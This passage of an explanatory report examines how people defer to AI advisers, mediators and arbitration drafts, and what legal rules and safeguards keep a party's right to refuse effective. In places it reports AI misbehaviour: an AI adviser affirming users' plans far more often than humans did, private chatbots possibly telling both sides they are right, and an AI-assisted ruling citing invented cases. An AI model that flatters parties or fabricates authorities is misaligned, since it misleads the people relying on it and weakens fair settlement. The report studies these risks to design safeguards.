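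These questions were designed so that the AI would get them wrong, and participants had little reason to expect that. Current models are right far more often, so following them is more sensible on average, but people also get less practice at noticing their mistakes. Parties to a dispute know more about their own case than most people know about the background of a film. The seller knows how many chairs left the workshop, but may know little about how a court would treat wobbly ones.

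### Where people resist

In other experiments, people deferred to the AI much less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

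Part of the explanation may be that the AI did not push people. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It seems to have adapted to the person it was advising, so people had less to resist. The experiment therefore can't show what people would have done if the AI had insisted on giving all £97.

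People also knew what they wanted to do with the money, and what they had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave after it. However, people can be swayed even when a question has no correct answer. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot moved people's moral judgements even when it gave no reasons. The difference could arise because judging a dilemma doesn't require people to give away their own prize money.

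In bargaining, people sometimes reject advice that would have helped them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player privately valued the colours differently. In one game an AI adviser recommended trades, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third an AI delegate traded on the player's behalf. All three used the same model, which traded better than people do. Its proposed trades created more joint value than the players' own, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them and went back to ordinary human trades. Only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. Even so, 44% of players liked the adviser best and 19% the delegate.

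These players kept control but did worse as a result, so the weight people give an AI's proposal doesn't prove whether they judged it well or simply deferred to it. Zhu and colleagues link such resistance to research from 2015 and 2018 on "algorithm aversion", in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make small errors. In the puzzle experiments, people likewise overrode the chatbot more once they could see its mistakes. This suggests that an AI mediator that makes one obvious error, such as giving a wrong delivery date, might lose the parties' trust on points where it is right.

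Power within a group can also outweigh an AI's suggestions. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) put 96 people into groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups an AI posted arguments against the emerging majority view, and in others it passed on the junior's messages. The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases, whatever the AI did. The counterarguments made the juniors feel less isolated and more satisfied, so an AI may leave a weaker party happier without changing the result.

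### Professionals who review the AI's work

A human arbitrator who signs an AI's draft should be harder to mislead than a student solving puzzles, but there is little evidence on this. No study seems to have measured how often arbitrators or judges correct AI-drafted rulings, and the Quebec arbitrator who cited invented cases is only one example.

A correction rate would be ambiguous anyway, because good drafts need few corrections. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI, which has the same weakness. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI-assisted estimates in pathology, avoids this problem. It counts only cases where the person's own estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the person's final answer was wrong. To be tested the same way, arbitrators would have to decide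 some cases before reading the draft.

The pathology study also measures anchoring, using a formula similar to the one for the weight of a proposal. If an arbitrator would have awarded the restaurant $4,000 but signs an award of $5,600 after reading a draft that awards $6,000, they would score 0.8. They could still truthfully say that they had not simply accepted the draft.

Legal training does not seem to prevent anchoring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists several studies that found anchoring in judges long before they had AI tools. It also cites research on asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. An AI's draft could therefore improve some rulings by pulling erratic judges towards a common standard, but it would also spread any errors it contained.

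Results from a trial programme may not hold in daily use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge whose response to an algorithm's score depends partly on the design of the experiment, including which cases come with a score. An arbitrator who sees one AI draft a month, and knows that researchers are watching, may read it more carefully than one who sees five a day.

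### What an AI adviser changes

Human mediators can also seem neutral and speak well, but an AI seems more neutral and speaks more fluently. In the donation experiment, the AI wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. Steven Shaw says in Wharton Executive Education's article that an AI's advice "carries few markers of doubt", the kind that would lead listeners to question a human expert. When a human mediator hesitates before naming a figure, the hesitation helps the parties judge how firm the figure is.

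Explanations can raise acceptance, though not reliably. In the court mediation experiment, a general explanation of how the process worked made people more willing to accept a plan when the mediator was a chatbot. Explanations specific to the case made people less willing to accept a plan that a human had drafted. The general explanation did not cover whether $6,000 was the right amount for the chairs, so the extra acceptance cannot have come from a better understanding of the terms.

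The AI was also more agreeable than human advisers, which could make settlement harder. It affirmed what the person was planning to do in 87% of the donation conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier and colleagues found that people who saw an adviser as agreeing with them also saw it as less manipulative. Someone who mediates between two people can't agree with both about the refund. But if the buyer and the seller each consult a chatbot privately, each may be told that their position is reasonable, and both may then refuse a proposal they would otherwise have accepted.

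A private AI could also protect a party by checking the mediator's proposal, as a lawyer would. It protects better if its mistakes differ from the mediator's. If the mediator and the seller's adviser run on the same model, and that model overestimates what courts award for faulty furniture, the adviser will confirm that $6,000 is fair.

### When AI agents receive the proposal

Some parties will let an AI agent answer for them, so it matters how far the agent defers to an AI's suggestions. There is little evidence on this. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) presented LLMs with earlier answers labelled as coming from friends, human experts or other LLMs, and found that they gave more weight to answers labelled as human experts' than to those labelled as other LLMs'. If this holds in negotiations, an agent might reject an AI mediator's proposal but accept the same terms if they were labelled as a human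 mediator's.

AI agents may be inconsistent in how much they defer to algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that how much eight LLMs said they trusted algorithms and human experts did not match whose predictions they relied on in simulated decisions. Its main results come from models available in mid-2024, so current agents may behave differently. No experiment seems to have given people and AI agents the same settlement proposal, which would be needed to find out who defers more.

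People also treat opponents differently when they believe them to be AI, at least at first. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human opened by offering about 3.0 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.5 to those labelled as AI. The amount they kept for themselves in the final agreements did not differ significantly with the opponent's label.

### From advice to settlements

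Both parties must accept a settlement, but a mistake in it usually favours one side, so only the other side has a reason to object. If an AI counts 40 wobbly chairs when the delivery note lists 25, the buyer has no reason to complain, and the seller has to notice the error. That leaves one check on the mistake, much like the single check that people so often failed to use in the advice experiments.

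How closely people follow advice seems to depend more on how much they know about the question than on whether the adviser is an AI. They followed the AI's advice closely on puzzles and film details, where they had no firm answer of their own, and on contract terms they had not considered. They followed it little when deciding what to do with their own money, and less than they should have when trading chips. A dispute includes both kinds of question. The restaurant owner knows how badly she needs cash before the opening, so an AI will probably not change her mind about that, but she does not know her chances in court. If an AI tells her they are 40% when they are really 60%, the amount she expects from a trial falls from $3,000 to $1,000. She may then accept a $2,000 refund as a good deal, even though she is still free to refuse it.

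The size of this effect in real disputes is unknown, because the laboratory experiments involved tiny sums, conversations that lasted minutes and no lawyers. Higher stakes reduced deference in the film experiments but did not come close to eliminating it. Two construction companies with legal teams will probably treat an AI's figure as one more opinion. A tenant arguing alone over a $1,000 deposit may never see another estimate of what her claim is worth, so the experiments on people without a view of their own are a better guide to what she will do.

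## What rules and safeguards keep the right to refuse effective?

A company cannot always escape the law on automated decisions by saying that a human has the final word. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's top court (the CJEU) better known as SCHUFA, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked the agency what data it held, it gave her a score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only informed its clients, who made the actual decisions.

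The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that the score could itself be such a decision. A calculated probability can count as a decision, and SCHUFA calculated this one automatically. The score also affected the woman significantly, because banks relied on it so heavily that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know the details.

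Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even with a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

### Does the ruling cover settlement proposals?

Suppose an AI mediator proposes that a landlord return $600 of a tenant's $1,000 deposit, and that parties accept 95% of its proposals. These proposals resemble the credit score that banks nearly always followed, but there the bank relied on the score and the borrower suffered the result. Here the tenant can accept or refuse the proposal herself, so the mediator's operator can argue that the AI has decided nothing about her. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the credit-score ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score. A court would probably want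 similar evidence about tenants, and how much weight they gave the proposals would be better evidence than how often they accepted them.

The ruling fits better when somebody else follows the AI. If a large landlord offers every tenant exactly what an AI suggests and never negotiates, the landlord is in the bank's position and the tenant in the borrower's. The same reasoning could apply to a marketplace employee who approves every refund decision an AI makes, or to an arbitrator who signs every draft. But a court might not extend a ruling about credit to these situations. If a tenant had explicitly agreed to the AI, the consent exception would also apply, though she could still ask for a human. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it would not help a furniture maker that trades as a company.

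### The AI Act looks at legal effects

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) uses a different test, listing certain uses of AI as high-risk in Annex III. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration and mediation. Recital 61 limits the coverage of alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

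According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a procedure that ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation has no such effects, so AI used in it is not high-risk under this point. AI that helps an arbitrator reach an award is high-risk. The outcome only has to bind one side, such as the trader in some consumer schemes. A provider can't avoid the classification simply by adding a human, so a tool like the AI Arbitrator would be high-risk in the EU even though a human signs its awards. The Resolution Simulator does much the same analysis, but it would probably not be high-risk because a party uses it and the draft covers only tools meant for dispute resolution bodies.

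Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira write in *Clashing Frameworks* (2025) that the classification requires providers to manage risks, test their data, write technical documentation and register the system. It also requires professional users to assign competent people to oversee the system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

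Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira want the EU to exempt commercial arbitration, wholly or in part, because it depends on the parties' freedom to choose their own procedure. Whether or not they are right, the Act oddly gives its full protection to two companies that arbitrate with specialist lawyers and none to a tenant who faces an AI's proposal alone. A signed settlement is also normally a contract, so a tenant can sue a landlord who breaks it. That weakens the Commission's reasoning, which is that a mediated agreement generally has no binding legal force, although the parties can ask a court to make it enforceable.

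The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) updates the rules for out-of-court consumer disputes and should give consumers more protection. Its recitals say parties should know in advance if automated tools will influence the outcome, and should be able to have a qualified person review that outcome. The directive also covers schemes that only propose a solution, so the right to a review should extend to non-binding proposals. That right will help only consumers who suspect something is wrong and ask for a review.

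### India's draft rules for courts

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which the court published for comment in June, would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. Judges could treat an AI's output only as advice and could not base a ruling on it alone. The officer supervising a system would keep "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" its output. Courts would have to tell the parties when AI materially assists with their case. Courts also could not use AI to predict the outcome of a dispute, so judges could not consult tools like the Resolution Simulator.

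These rules protect officials' formal authority well, but it would be hard to tell whether officials were using it. Each High Court would publish a yearly report on its AI systems, audits and incidents, but would not have to include how often officials rejected an AI's output. Officials could also skip checking an output if they recorded a reason.

The draft doesn't mention mediation or arbitration. In September, Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* advised arbitrators not to copy the draft wholesale, because a court is a single public institution, while lawyers, arbitrators and arbitration providers each use AI for different purposes. It also warned that confidentiality could completely hide misuse in arbitration. Mediation is usually confidential too, and a mediator gives no written ruling that a court could examine later.

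### Getting out afterwards

Suppose an AI counts 40 wobbly chairs although the delivery note lists only 25, and the furniture maker owes $8,000 instead of $5,000 as a result. In arbitration, the award would normally give reasons, so the furniture maker could find the mistake. The mistake alone would not justify annulling the award, but the reasons might reveal grounds for annulment, as the invented citations did in Quebec.

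If the seller had instead accepted $8,000 in mediation, the agreement might contain little more than the amount and two signatures. To undo it, the seller would need a reason that contract law recognises, such as fraud or duress. A mediator's honest miscount will rarely be enough when the seller could have checked the delivery note. The seller may also struggle to prove where the figure came from, because rules like UNCITRAL's generally keep a mediator's proposals out of court.

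| | Arbitrator's award | Accepted settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Can a party refuse it? | No, once it has agreed to arbitrate | Yes, until it accepts |
| Are there written reasons to examine? | Usually | Usually not |
| What can undo it? | Corruption, bias, unfair procedure, exceeding the arbitrator's powers | Incapacity, an invalid contract, serious misconduct by the mediator |
| Is an honest mistake about the facts enough? | Generally not | Rarely |
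| Which treaty helps to enforce it abroad? | New York Convention | Singapore Convention on Mediation |

The Singapore Convention lets a party enforce a mediated settlement of an international commercial dispute directly in the countries that have joined. It does not cover consumer, family or employment disputes. A court can refuse enforcement on a few grounds, including a serious breach of the standards that apply to the mediator, but it is unclear which standards would apply to software. The Convention also defines a mediator as a "third person", so a settlement reached with an AI alone might not qualify. Having a human mediator in charge would remove most of that doubt.

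A non-binding role can therefore leave a party with less review than a binding one. The justification is that the party could have refused, which is convincing if it was able to judge the proposal. A party that could not judge it has lost the main protection mediation offers and has few others, so safeguards need to work before the party accepts.

### Before a party answers

One safeguard that takes only a few minutes is to have each party write down the figure it would accept, and why, before it sees the AI's. A seller who has written $4,000 will notice that a $6,000 proposal is $2,000 higher, and can look for the reason. People's earlier plans also mattered a great deal in the donation experiment, though they may have had firm views whether or not anyone asked. Writing down a figure may prevent some settlements if people become attached to it, and it helps little if they have no idea what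 the case is worth.

It probably suits arbitrators better, since they can judge a case without the AI. An arbitrator could write a short provisional decision before opening the AI's draft, though this would use up much of the time the draft was meant to save. The European Commission's draft guidelines favour this order. Under them, a tool can avoid the high-risk classification if it compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the judge has missed, but not if it writes the draft. Tools for arbitrators should be eligible for the same exception.

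An AI mediator could also offer several proposals instead of one. This works best when the dispute involves more than money. The restaurant owner might choose between a $6,000 refund, replacement chairs before the opening, and a smaller refund with a discount on the next order. If the options are just refunds of $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000, the seller will pick $4,000 and the buyer $8,000, leaving them no closer to a deal. The AI still chooses which proposals to offer.

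Keeping answers private protects each party from pressure by the other. Adri shows each party how the other voted, so a tenant who hesitates over $600 may learn that the landlord has already agreed and only she is holding up the deal. With private answers, as in the Manhattan court's procedure, she can decide without that pressure. Private answers take no extra time and may produce more settlements because accepting doesn't weaken anyone's position. But two sides who were close to a deal may never find out.

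More time seems to help only if people use it to learn something. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people followed a chatbot's wrong answers about as often without a time limit as with one. Time to consult a lawyer is more useful, but less so for small claims. Advice that costs $300 pays for itself if it improves the furniture maker's settlement by 5% of a $6,000 refund, but a tenant with a $1,000 deposit at stake would need to gain 30% of it. Free advice services or a few days to withdraw after accepting would suit small claims better. Either could reduce the number of settlements, since an approaching deadline seems to have pushed many of Dickinson and Hunnicutt's students to agree.

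### Before the money moves

An intermediary that holds the money needs different safeguards, because the losing party cannot refuse to pay. One is a cap on the sums an AI may release by itself, which limits the damage from a single mistake without delaying smaller payments. But small disputes are usually too small to justify the cost of suing, so a $1,000 cap would confine the AI to cases where its decision is final in practice. Small errors could also add up across thousands of these cases.

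A cap works better with a delay between the decision and the payment, so that the loser can object while the money is still there. The delay is cheap for most sellers. Waiting two weeks for $8,000 costs about $31 if the seller borrows at 10% a year, though a business short of cash could suffer much more. The intermediary can reduce the cost by paying out whatever is not in dispute. If the furniture maker has already offered to return $2,000, the buyer can have that at once, and only the other $8,000 waits. A delay is useless unless somebody can stop the payment, and Crapis and colleagues' escrow for AI agents makes an evaluator's decision final as soon as it is recorded.

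A human could hear appeals. Suppose an AI rules on 10,000 disputes, the loser appeals in 5% of them, and each appeal costs $150 to decide. That comes to $75,000, or $7.50 per dispute, which a marketplace could add to its fees. Charging the loser the full $150 would discourage nearly everyone from appealing over a $200 order, though it would be simpler. The reviewer should read the evidence before the AI's ruling, because reading the ruling first may sway them towards it. Appeals suit an AI that enforces or makes binding rulings. In mediation, the equivalent is a human mediator who takes a fresh look at the case when a party asks and doesn't treat the request as a refusal to settle.

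### Checking the AI across many cases

None of these safeguards helps a party who doesn't notice that anything is wrong. Using several different models might, because one may catch what another misses. Three people from Kleros, a company that settles disputes with crowdsourced jurors, gave LLMs 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. They gave the models the same instructions and rules as the human jurors who had decided the cases, and described the test in *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* on Wolters Kluwer's blog.

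ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, decided 11 of the cases differently from Opus 4.7. Ten of those changes favoured the exchange, leaving customers with only 5 wins. Opus 4.8 was stricter about requiring customers to prove their claims. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, but Opus 4.8 ruled that the customer had not proved the claim, though it agreed that Lemon's defence was weak.

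A company that knew these results could name the most favourable model in its contracts. The three from Kleros suggest approved lists of models, disclosure of the model and version, a way to challenge the choice, and panels of several models whose leanings would average out. They did not test a panel, and leanings cancel out only if they point in different directions. Their figures suggest that the leanings of these three models would not have averaged out much. The two Claude versions both sided with the customer in 4 cases, and ChatGPT's vote could have added at most 3 more, so a majority of the models would have ruled for the customer in 4 to 7 of the 99 cases. The jurors may not have been right either, so the test can't show which model judged best.

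A panel may be more useful for flagging cases that need human review. At least one of the three models disagreed with the others in 12 to 18 of the cases. Sending only those to a human would leave the rest as fast as before, although mistakes that all three models made would still get through. This suits awards and escrow decisions, where the outcome is often all or nothing. In mediation, the parties could see each model's figure separately. A seller who sees $3,500, $5,000 and $6,500 learns how uncertain the advice is, which a single figure would hide. But each side may seize on the figure it likes best and refuse to compromise.

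Providers could also publish how often parties accept an AI's proposals and how often arbitrators change its drafts. This would cause no delay and need not reveal anything about individual cases. But the figures would be ambiguous on their own, and providers may hesitate to publish them after the SCHUFA ruling. A high acceptance rate, though useful in advertising, could help someone argue in court that the AI makes the real decisions.

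The rates would be more informative alongside a blind check. A provider could pick 2% of cases at random and pay an independent human to work out a refund from the same evidence without seeing the AI's figure. If the AI's refunds were $500 lower on average, the provider would find out even if both sides had accepted them without complaint. At $150 per check, this would cost $30,000 for 10,000 disputes, or $3 per dispute. Such checks suit every role, but they help the people whose cases revealed the problem only if the provider is willing to reopen those cases.
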